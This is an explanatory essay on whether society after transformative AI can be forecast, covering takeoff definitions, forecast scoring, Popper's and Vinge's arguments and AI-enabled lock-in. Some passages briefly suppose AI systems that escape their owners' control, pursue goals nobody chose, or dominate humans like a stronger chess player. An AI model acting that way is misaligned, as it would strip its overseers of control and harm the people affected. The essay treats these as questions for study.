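# How far society after transformative AI can be forecast before intermediate capabilities exist

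## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast informative

Forecasts of society after transformative AI are claims about how people would live, earn and govern themselves once artificial intelligence has changed the world about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Economists, philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have made such claims for decades, mostly long before anyone could build the machines. Keynes, for example, predicted in 1930 that richer generations would work fewer hours. The question is how much anyone can learn from such forecasts in advance, and when it would be better to wait until there are weaker AI systems to study.

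In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor in 2015, the Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued that whoever owns the machines will dominate the economy and much of society. If a robot could take over a worker's job and earn the same pay, a worker who owned the robot would keep the income and gain free time. If somebody else owned it, the owner would collect what the robot earned, and the worker would have to look for a new job at lower pay. Freeman did not expect machines to do all the work, since he thought people would keep the tasks at which machines have the smallest advantage. But he held that his conclusion stands regardless of how fast machines approach or exceed human skills.

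If that last claim is right, a reader in 2015 had little reason to wait for better evidence. But the claim assumes, among other things, that owners stay in control of their machines and that courts keep enforcing property rights, and a reader in 2015 had no such machines with which to check either assumption.

### Transformative AI and what comes before it

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This report uses this definition. Because people can disagree about what is comparable, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly human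 cost, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main cause of the transition.

Companies and governments use "transformative" far more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to make the term more precise by sorting AI into three levels according to the practically irreversible change it could cause. The lowest level covers change in a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. The next covers change in most of life, as electricity brought. The highest, which they call radically transformative, covers change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and is roughly what Karnofsky means by the term. They left open the important question of whether the lower levels come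 first and serve as warning signs. The research group Convergence Analysis stresses that there is also a lag between when someone develops transformative AI and when it transforms society.

Intermediate capabilities are AI abilities that arrive before transformative AI and may show what it will be like, such as the ability to automate much of AI research. To tell whether such a capability has arrived, forecasters choose a milestone, a stated sign that people can check. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which is reached when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is much more precise than "AI can program", although outsiders have to infer which the company would choose.

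Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large effects to far exceeding human ability. In a fast takeoff, this period is so short or abrupt that weaker systems do not transform society before the strongest ones arrive. In a slow takeoff they do, though even a slow takeoff might take only a few years.

Writers measure takeoff differently, which causes a lot of confusion. *Superintelligence 6* sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. So a five-year takeoff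 would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and might well be slow by Christiano's.

The economic test has its own weakness. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and still have no large effect on total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output, its output quadruples every year, and the rest of the economy stays constant. Total output grows by 3% in the first year, 12% in the second and 42% in the third, then more than doubles in the fourth. Output did not double over any four-year period before that, so the takeoff was fast by Christiano's test. Yet AI grew at a constant rate, and by the end of the third year it made up about two fifths of the economy. Most people would say that weaker systems had transformed society by then, so the takeoff was slow in the sense that matters for what people could have learned along the way.

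### Endpoint, path and conditional forecasts

Forecasts about the society in the 2015 question can take different forms. An endpoint forecast describes the outcome without the steps leading to it, for example that the owners of the machines will receive nearly all income. A path forecast gives order and timing, for example that AI will take over most office work before robots take over most manual work, and that wages will fall below half of national income by 2035. A conditional forecast describes what follows if something else happens, for example that if machines can do every job for less than a living wage, people without property or public support will have no income.

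The endpoint is the furthest away of these, but it is not necessarily the hardest to forecast. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller who will quite predictably have arrived after five hours, though nobody may be able to say where she will be after one.

The comparison with a traveller makes forecasting look a bit too easy, because society as a whole has no destination that it intends to reach. Bostrom instead conjectures that, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is true, forecasters can list some eventual capabilities without knowing the route to them. But Bostrom did not extend this to how people will use the capabilities, which may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on law and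 culture, on individual choices and on chance. A forecast that machines will eventually be able to do all work is therefore safer than a forecast that their owners will rule, which is what the person in 2015 was asking about.

Freeman's thesis is essentially that workers gain if they own the machines that replace them and lose if others do. A conditional forecast like this needs no date, and people can influence whether its condition is met, which is why Freeman could go on to recommend that employees hold shares in their firms. But nobody can check the forecast until the condition is met, and it may only ever be partly met. If machines end up doing most of the work and pension funds own most of the machines, Freeman's supporters and his critics could both say the result supported their view.

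Path forecasts can be tested sooner. Freeman made something close to one when he wrote that in universities the replacement robots were already "in clear sight", as online lecture courses. Anyone can check that claim against university payrolls without waiting for robots to do everything else.

### When a forecast is informative

A forecast is informative if it beats a baseline or changes a decision. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two merits, calling the match between forecasts and events "quality" and the benefit that decision-makers get from using forecasts "value".

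A baseline is a simple prediction that requires no special insight, such as "no change" or the past frequency of the event. Bostrom set a lower bar than beating a baseline, counting the ability to rule out even one scenario as a degree of predictability. That is a reasonable use of the word, but ruling out a scenario that nobody expected doesn't give people information they can use.

Comparing a forecast with a baseline requires a score. The standard one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

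$$(p - o)^2$$

Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The overall score is the average across many forecasts. Brier added the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here.

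The squaring discourages forecasters from exaggerating their confidence. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Brier illustrated the comparison with a baseline using ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. Someone who knew only that it rained on three of the ten occasions, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42, more than twice the forecaster's error.

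Ten rain forecasts are a small sample, and for transformative AI there are no cases yet. The baseline is also open to dispute. Karnofsky noted that two comparable transitions had occurred in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. If both are averaged over the whole period, the chance of another in any given twenty years is about 0.4%, but if only the last 300 years are counted, it is nearly 7%. A forecast of 5% is therefore either far above the baseline or slightly below it, depending on which period is used, and no data can settle that choice.

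This is why the second test matters so much for distant events. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the standard rule from weather forecasting. If a precaution costs *C* and avoids a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds *C*/*L*. If the cost is one tenth of the loss, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 10%.

Karnofsky's forecast shows that a probability can matter before anyone can score it. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He wrote that the question had many features of the ones he considers nearly impossible to forecast, but he still called his estimate of at least 10% important to ranking AI risk as highly as his organisation planned to. The difference between his two figures was worth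 arguing about because a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is justified at a 10% chance but not at a 1% chance.

Bad forecasts change decisions too, so a forecast is useful only if it changes them for the better. Weather forecasters can check this over a season. Palmer and Richardson assign a value of 0 to decisions based on past frequency alone and 1 to decisions made with perfect foresight. A forecast that leads to worse decisions than past frequency would scores below 0. For rainfall in Europe in the summer of 2014, they compared a single detailed forecast, which names one outcome, with an ensemble of forecasts, which yields probabilities. The single forecast had no value for users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss. The ensemble had more value for every user. People worried about a catastrophe often have cheap precautions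 and an enormous loss to avoid, so they are among the users who benefit least from a single confident story about the future and need to know how probable it is.

The two tests are related. The value of a set of probability forecasts, averaged over all ratios of cost to loss between 0 and 1, equals its improvement over the baseline in Brier score. The tests can still give different results for a particular person with a particular decision, because a forecaster may beat the baseline by a wide margin on matters that person can do nothing about.

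### Distance in years and in capability steps

The distance to a future society can be measured in years or in capability steps, meaning the successive abilities that AI has to gain on the way. The two measures stay proportional when progress is steady, but not when it speeds up. Suppose five steps remain and take four years, two years, one year, six months and three months. After seven years the forecaster has seen three steps, and the last two make up 40% of the distance in capability but will take only nine months.

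Whether to measure a forecast's distance in years or in intermediate capabilities still to be developed depends on the source of the uncertainty. More years bring more elections, wars and generational change, but uncertainty about what the AI systems will be like grows with the number of capabilities still to come. If many of those capabilities are still missing nine months before transformative AI, a forecaster can be fairly sure who will be in government and still know very little about the systems that government will have to deal with.

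A forecaster can also foresee a step but badly misjudge its date. In a January 2023 report, the researcher Tom Davidson included a "wakeup time", after which investors recognise the importance of AI and spend far more on training it. He guessed 2034. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, already called that date far too late and suggested the moment might have passed. Forecast dates for the Automated Coder have also moved, although the milestone has not changed. The AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. A later update from the group explains that its original model measures the distance to the milestone in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The modellers estimate that distance from the length of the coding tasks AI can handle.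 To turn it into a date, they must also assume how fast effective compute will grow.

How far ahead a forecast looks affects its value as well as its accuracy. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, describe the head of a relief organisation who learns on Sunday that a hurricane will probably reach the US East coast on Friday, but not where. She makes some initial plans, knowing that Monday's forecast will be better but that changing her plans will have a cost. In their mathematical model of such decisions, large changes of plan cost disproportionately more than small ones. Short-range forecasts are worth the most when adjustment costs are low, and even when those costs are high, the most valuable forecast often looks only one or two periods ahead. They also studied 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasts and found that errors fell most at long range, but that for many users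 the smaller gains at short and medium range produced most of the added value.

That is a serious argument for waiting, but it depends on the model's assumption that the decision-maker can always adjust later, with some penalty. Nobody can adjust after lock-in, a state in which institutions or values persist for a very long time. And if the steps keep getting shorter, each new forecast leaves less time to act on it.

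As of December 2026, AI systems have some intermediate capabilities, such as writing software and doing some AI research work. Most people still live on wages, and no society exists in which machines do all the work. Anyone can now score the path forecasts whose dates have passed. No one can yet score Freeman's answer about the endpoint, but readers can ask whether what they have learned about AI since 2015 makes it more or less believable.

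## Arguments about what can be foreseen beyond superhuman AI

Freeman's forecast fails if owners lose control of their machines, but a reader in 2015 could have identified that risk. Several writers make the more basic objection that society after transformative AI depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, or on minds more capable than any forecaster's, and that careful forecasting cannot overcome this. If they are right, forecasters should stop at the arrival of superhuman AI, whatever they learn about the systems that come before it.

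### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general version of the objection. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of historical development and use them to predict the next stage of history, as Marxists did when they predicted the end of capitalism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper's book *The Poverty of Historicism*, reproduces the outline he gave in the preface of 1957. Its core is short:

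1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only learn tomorrow. For example, anyone who could have said in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge. Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a proof, but he said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

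Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that the premise is true only because of how Popper defines his terms. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. People may still correctly predict what later generations will accept as knowledge, but under this definition, whatever they correctly predict doesn't count as future knowledge. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know the right answers to some exam questions, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

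The reply succeeds logically, but it leaves much of Popper's view intact, since the essay accepts that things nobody knows today will probably influence the course of history. The remaining question is how much a particular forecast depends on the content of a discovery. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set, and someone in 2015 could likewise have predicted that machines would write software, even without knowing how engineers would train them. It is harder to predict whether owners will stay in control of such machines, because that depends on whether researchers find a workable method of control and how much it costs.

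Popper exempted conditional predictions. He said his argument was compatible with testing a social theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions, and that it ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. His argument therefore doesn't rule out Freeman's claim that workers gain if they own the machines. But the exemption covers fewer predictions once AI does science, because new knowledge will then influence much more of what happens in any decade.

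Popper also argued, in a passage Farnam Street quotes, that scientists must test a law on new cases, but human history is a single process. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Hudelson objected in 1980 that Popper fails to show that there are no laws of social development or that people cannot know them. Even if he is right, a forecaster relying on such a law must still produce and test it, and there are only two earlier transitions of comparable size to test it on.

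### Vinge's wall and the replies to it

Popper's proof was about a predictor forecasting itself, but once AI systems make the discoveries, people will be trying to forecast minds more capable than their own. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that forecasters would then have to discard their models. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity, within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem before others because their job was to extrapolate, and they had begun to see "an opaque wall across the future".

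His reasoning was an analogy. Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. As an argument against foresight, it goes roughly like this:

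1. Animals cannot understand or foresee human society.
2. Superhuman minds will stand to people roughly as people stand to animals.
3. Therefore people cannot understand or foresee a society of superhuman minds.

In 1998 the economist Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, hoping to get it properly examined. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week discussion followed on an email list. Many of the commenters thought Vinge had overstated how little people could know.

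The programmer Hal Finney doubted the premise that animals cannot predict humans. In a post in the selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he argued that insects predict humans quite well in the ways that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time with no idea of what humans are thinking. So even if people were like ants to a superhuman mind, they might correctly predict some of what it does. The point is sound but not reassuring for anyone forecasting society, because a cockroach may predict enough to survive in a kitchen without understanding social facts such as who owns the house.

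Hanson disputed the comparison with goldfish, arguing that they fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and fairly mature sciences of mind, and groups of humans already manage systems that no single member could understand. He saw no reason to think that people could not grasp whatever new concepts might be needed to describe superhuman minds. Damien Sullivan, another participant, compared the gap between superhuman and human minds to the gap between a computer with a lot of memory and one with little. The computer with less memory can run the same kinds of program if it has enough time and space.

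Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He could have argued more strongly that Hanson's argument is only about comprehension, and that forecasting a society takes more than being able to understand it. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found. Similarly, people might understand a superhuman society perfectly well once somebody explained it, even if they could not have described it thirty years earlier.

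Bostrom replied that the claim would be paralysing if true. If nothing can be known about the world after superhuman AI, then nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect it, and there is no reason to try to make the transition go well. This doesn't show that the claim is false, but anyone who accepts the claim has to accept that consequence. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" meant. A future is completely unpredictable only if a forecaster has no grounds for thinking any possibility likelier than any other. The American presidential election of 1996 was not unpredictable in this sense, because the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Clinton even though nobody knew for certain who would win. Nielsen found it ridiculous to call a world with superhuman AI completely unpredictable. He was much less confident about how social, political and economic institutions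 would evolve, because forecasters find that hard enough in existing societies.

Vinge ended up defending a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found this hard to object to and thought the real disagreement was now about time. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of further technology could produce minds and a world that are very hard to envision, while Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson pressed Vinge for an analysis that would support such speed and was disappointed. Nine days later he gave up on the discussion, saying that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

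The mild claim, that forecasts will get worse, doesn't give forecasters a point at which to stop, because their forecasts could still be better than nothing. Vinge wrote that if takeoff is slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like is a matter of life and death. He also thought some developments before superhuman intelligence could be foreseen. In 1993 he expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs. In 1998 he suggested watching how engineers build software. If they kept using deterministic methods, he would bet on large systems becoming unmanageable and progress stalling. If the most powerful systems came to rely on nondeterministic methods closer to biology, he thought superhuman intelligence was probably on its way. The neural networks behind current AI systems, which developers train rather than write line by line, are much closer to that biological approach.

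Mike Lorrey, a participant in the email discussion, suggested that the wall was a horizon. He argued that people will see further as their own intelligence improves, so the incomprehensible part of the future will always stay ahead of them. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to somebody who became greater than human. For everyone else he still called it a wall, because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Lorrey's suggestion helps present forecasters only if their abilities, or those of tools they can trust, improve about as fast as the systems they are trying to forecast.

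The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that an unpredictable future is nothing new. He wrote that by Vinge's definition, the stock market and most weather are singularities that never stop. He asked how many people in the early 1950s had envisioned life after the sexual revolution, or how many in the 1440s had envisioned a society where most people can read. One reader answered that forecasters know a lot about the things on Szabo's list. They cannot predict a share's price next month, but they have a fair idea of long-run returns and of how much prices swing. Climate scientists disagree about a few degrees of warming, not thousands. The reader thought forecasters could not give even such ranges after superhuman AI, because they could not say whether growth would soar or whether any humans would be left.

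Szabo's examples are a good reason not to treat superhuman AI as the first development to make forecasts fail, but they offer little reassurance that the society after it can be described in advance. If people in 1950 could not foresee family life in 1970, when humans were still making all the decisions, anyone describing daily life after superhuman AI should expect to do worse.

### Predicting the win without the moves

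A tighter argument than Vinge's analogy is that, to know what a smarter mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart yourself. The wording comes from Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had taken part in the 1998 discussion. People often credit the argument to Vinge, but his 1993 essay does not contain it. Yudkowsky was trying to sort out what people meant by "singularity", and he found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

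The school Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's own school, Intelligence Explosion, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, holds that smarter minds will use their intelligence to make minds smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process rapidly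 reaches superintelligence.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not change the trend. That contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, on which progress would speed up sharply, and the strong Event Horizon claim, on which nobody can say anything about 2099. A writer therefore cannot treat Kurzweil's dates, Good's mechanism for rapid progress and Vinge's limit on prediction as a single theory.

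Extending curves can also mislead, as the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko pointed out in 1998. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He said people had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computing, each time choosing whatever was growing fastest and was about to slow down. Vinge accepted the point but answered that computing deserved more attention than the earlier trends, because there is a plausible causal link between powerful hardware and superhuman intelligence. Forecasters need a causal argument of this kind, since a curve by itself gives no reason to expect it to continue.

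To illustrate the strong Event Horizon claim, Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* gives the general argument in a form that is easy to check:

1. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence.
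2. You are not a superintelligence.
3. Therefore you cannot always predict what a superintelligence would do.

This argument is valid, but it shows only that prediction will not always succeed, whereas an opaque wall requires that it never succeed. In chess, for example, an amateur watching a master play a beginner cannot foresee the master's moves but can be almost certain who will win. LessWrong makes the general point that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how.

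The reply disposes of the absolute claim. How much it helps with a whole society is less clear, because chess gives the spectator several pieces of knowledge for free. The rules fix what counts as winning, and both players want to win. The spectator also knows that one player is much stronger, which is where the confidence comes from. Chess federations express strength in Elo ratings, under which a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score, with a draw counting as half a point,

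$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A rating lead of 400 points gives a player an expected score of 0.91. With no lead, the expected score is 0.50, and the spectator has no basis for predicting the winner even if she understands what both players want. A world with one dominant AI system resembles the master against the beginner, while a world with several systems of similar ability and conflicting goals resembles a match between equals. In the second world, a forecaster who knew the systems' goals still could not tell whose would prevail.

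A spectator who knows that White will win a chess game can predict almost nothing about whether a particular pawn will still be on the board at the end, because White cares about the pawn only so far as it helps to deliver checkmate. Questions about society after transformative AI are often similar. Whether most people will have an income, a vote or a job may be incidental to the goals of the most powerful systems or their owners.

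In a 1998 comment, Bostrom made an early attempt to apply the idea to a whole world. He proposed listing the values that the most influential people would plausibly hold when the first superintelligence is created. Each value defines an end state, the arrangement of the world that satisfies it best, and the world would probably settle into one of these. He called this the track hypothesis. It would reduce an unlimited range of futures to a fairly short list, but Bostrom saw that a forecaster who picked the right entry might still not know much about the future. If the dominant value were pleasure, someone would still have to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most of it. He also assumed that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, which AI safety researchers now consider easy to make.

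The reply from chess works for a society only if a forecaster knows the goals of everyone powerful enough to affect the outcome and roughly how powerful each of them is. Those goals must also stay stable long enough to matter and be relevant to the question. Freeman's claim that the owners of the robots will rule meets the last requirement better than most, since it is directly about who gets what they want, but it assumes that the machines pursue their owners' goals and that nobody stronger than the owners has different goals.

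Some forecasts require less knowledge because very different goals would lead to the same behaviour. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that spreads into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which makes sense if more matter and energy would help with almost anything it might want. Nielsen was sceptical of the general pattern, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can each claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same niche. It is still reasonable to assume by default that most goals call for more resources, but this assumption leads to forecasts about expansion and competition and very few about how people will live.

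### Stories with many steps

A forecaster who knew the goals could still go wrong by telling the story in too much detail. The argument against detailed stories needs no theory of knowledge or intelligence:

1. A story is true only if every step in it is true.
2. Each step has some chance of being false.
3. Therefore every uncertain step makes the story less likely, and a long enough story is probably false.

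If a story has ten steps, each has an 80% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole story is right is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11%. With twenty such steps it is about 1%. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because details make a story easier to imagine. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others had to judge a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The longer story got the higher probability, although it cannot happen unless the shorter one does.

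The figure of 11% depends heavily on independence, and steps in a story about AI are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is in a state where each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and a 25% chance that it is in a state where each has only a 35% chance. Each step taken alone still has a probability of 80%. But the chance of all ten is now

$$0.75 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.35^{10} \approx 0.45$$

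which is four times as high. If the steps always happened together or not at all, the story would be as likely as any one of them, at 80%. If they tended to get in each other's way, it could be impossible. Anyone who multiplies probabilities therefore has to use the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. Sceptics of some outcome easily forget this when they divide the road to it into many stages and assign each stage a moderate probability of its own. That method can make almost anything look unlikely.

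Even where the steps are independent, an unlikely story can be the best one available. In 1998 Mitchell Porter suggested listing every question on which scenarios of the future disagree and making a matrix with one cell for each combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. If the favoured answer to each has an 80% chance, the cell with all ten favoured answers has a probability of 11%, and each of its nearest rivals has less than 3%. A forecaster may therefore be right both to call a story the most likely one and to bet against it. Vinge liked the matrix but noted that scenario writers often gain by concentrating on three or four cases. Those cases may together cover only a small part of what could happen.

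The multiplication makes each path improbable, but an outcome that many paths lead to may still be likely, like the arrival of Bostrom's traveller. If machines could take over most work by starting in offices, in factories, or in both at once, the unreliability of each detailed account would not make that outcome less likely. However, anyone who believes in the outcome for this reason needs to explain why the paths converge, and the unreliability of the accounts doesn't explain that.

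### Limits, possible machines and the completion conjecture

The best-founded reasons for convergence come from physics. Nielsen recommended starting with what can be ruled out. If relativity is right, no future mind can send a signal faster than light. A quantum device that copies unknown states is also impossible, which two groups of researchers noticed in 1982 using physics known since the 1920s. Computer science also has problems, such as Succinct Circuit Value, that provably have no efficient solution on an ordinary computer. If the theories behind these results hold, superhuman intelligence could not get around them, so forecasters can use them without knowing what superhuman minds will want.

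Exclusions of this kind occasionally apply to institutions. Vinge imagined minds that think a million times faster than their human keepers. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so such a mind would wait more than 18 hours of subjective time for a message to arrive and as long again for the answer. If such minds ever run a government or a company that spans the planet, they will probably have to leave many decisions to local parts of it, as empires did before the telegraph. This conclusion holds whatever the minds want, as long as they need quick decisions, but it does not let us predict what they will decide.

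The engineer Eric Drexler looked for machines that some future industry could build, even if nobody could build them yet, and called the method exploratory engineering. An engineer using this method chooses a device that well-tested physics can describe, designs it with generous safety margins, and calculates its performance. The margins can be wasteful because the design only has to work on paper and never has to compete with a better one. If the calculation is sound, future technology can do at least this well, so the result is a lower bound on what is possible, whereas the speed of light is an upper bound.

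Rocketry shows what the method can and cannot deliver. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that links the speed a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust, $v_e$, and the ratio of its mass when full to its mass when empty:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_f}$$

Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The rocket equation then gives a mass ratio of about 8, so a rocket that is seven eighths propellant could reach orbit. This was a good reason to believe spaceflight was possible half a century before anyone achieved it. But nobody could have inferred from the equation that governments would pay for the first large rockets to deliver bombs, or that the first satellite would start a political crisis. Drexler's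 main example in *Nanosystems* (1992) was a factory that builds products by putting molecules in chosen places. Decades later, nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works this way. This does not refute his calculations, but it does show that a proof of feasibility is little help in predicting when something will be built.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that if research continues, people will eventually build every important capability that can be built. The case for it is that many people look for useful capabilities, that there is usually more than one way to get them, and that people seldom lose them. Anders Sandberg observed in the 1998 discussion that societies have forgotten individual techniques, such as the recipe for Roman concrete, but that a Greek engineer could on the whole do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier and a few more things.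 Bostrom's comment in the same discussion gives an example of different routes to the same capabilities. He thought that superintelligence would fairly soon lead to Drexler's kind of manufacturing, and vice versa, so someone could expect both without knowing which would come first.

The conjecture is difficult to test. If an expected capability never arrives, a defender can say that it was impossible or unimportant, or that research in that field had effectively stopped. The conjecture also doesn't predict when capabilities will arrive or cover the period in between, when the order of their arrival may matter a great deal. For example, Bostrom argues that molecular manufacturing without superintelligence would speed up technology but not bring a singularity, because designing complex machines would remain very hard. Predicting who will own the machines that do arrive, and whether owning them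 will mean anything, requires a different argument.

### Lock-in

One such argument is about how long institutions could last. Political institutions are hard to forecast over centuries partly because they keep changing. If something stopped the changes, a forecast for the distant future would be no harder than a forecast for the date at which they stopped. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

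1. Institutions drift from their original purposes largely because their members die or change their minds, because successors reinterpret those purposes, and because rivals overthrow them.
2. AI systems need not die, and an institution could store their values as digital information and copy it without error.
3. An institution run by such systems, with enough power to defend itself, could prevent drift from within and defeat threats from outside.
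4. Therefore it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or even longer.

The claim about copying is the easiest to support. Anyone who keeps several copies of a file can compare them regularly and repair any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given place between checks, the chance that at least two have an error there is about three in a trillion. More copies and more frequent checks reduce that chance further. The institution could also keep copies of the original AI systems and ask them what an instruction was supposed to mean, which courts can't do with an old constitution because its drafters are dead.

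The other premises are more demanding. Developers would have to be able to make AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, or the locked-in goals would be ones nobody chose. The institution would also need power that no rival could match, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set it up. They argue that such a lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

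If the institution had a 1% chance of losing control in each century, which would be remarkably low by historical standards, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 0.007% per century. Extending its officials' lives would not reduce the risk nearly that far. The institution would need to have removed almost every cause of failure, including those that nobody had thought of.

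Popper's argument also applies here, because future discoveries are an obvious source of such failures. A new weapon, or a new way to tamper with AI systems, could undo an institution that had defended itself against everything its founders knew about. If the completion conjecture is right, this danger shrinks as technology approaches its limits, since fewer important discoveries are left to make. The future might then become easier to forecast after a very long and unpredictable period of invention. But an institution that locks itself in early might ban research that threatens it, in which case the conjecture's condition would fail and some capabilities would never arrive. So even which technologies are eventually developed could depend on who gains control and when.

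None of this shows which institutions would last. Suppose that either everybody will share the income from machines or a few owners will keep it. A forecaster thinks these outcomes equally likely and is certain that one of them will be locked in by 2060. She can then be sure that the arrangement in 2200 will be the same as in 2100, but she can give each arrangement only a 50% chance. Her forecasts for both years would get a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast of a coin toss. After 2060 she could see which arrangement had been locked in and answer correctly for both years, but by then nobody could use her answer to change the outcome.

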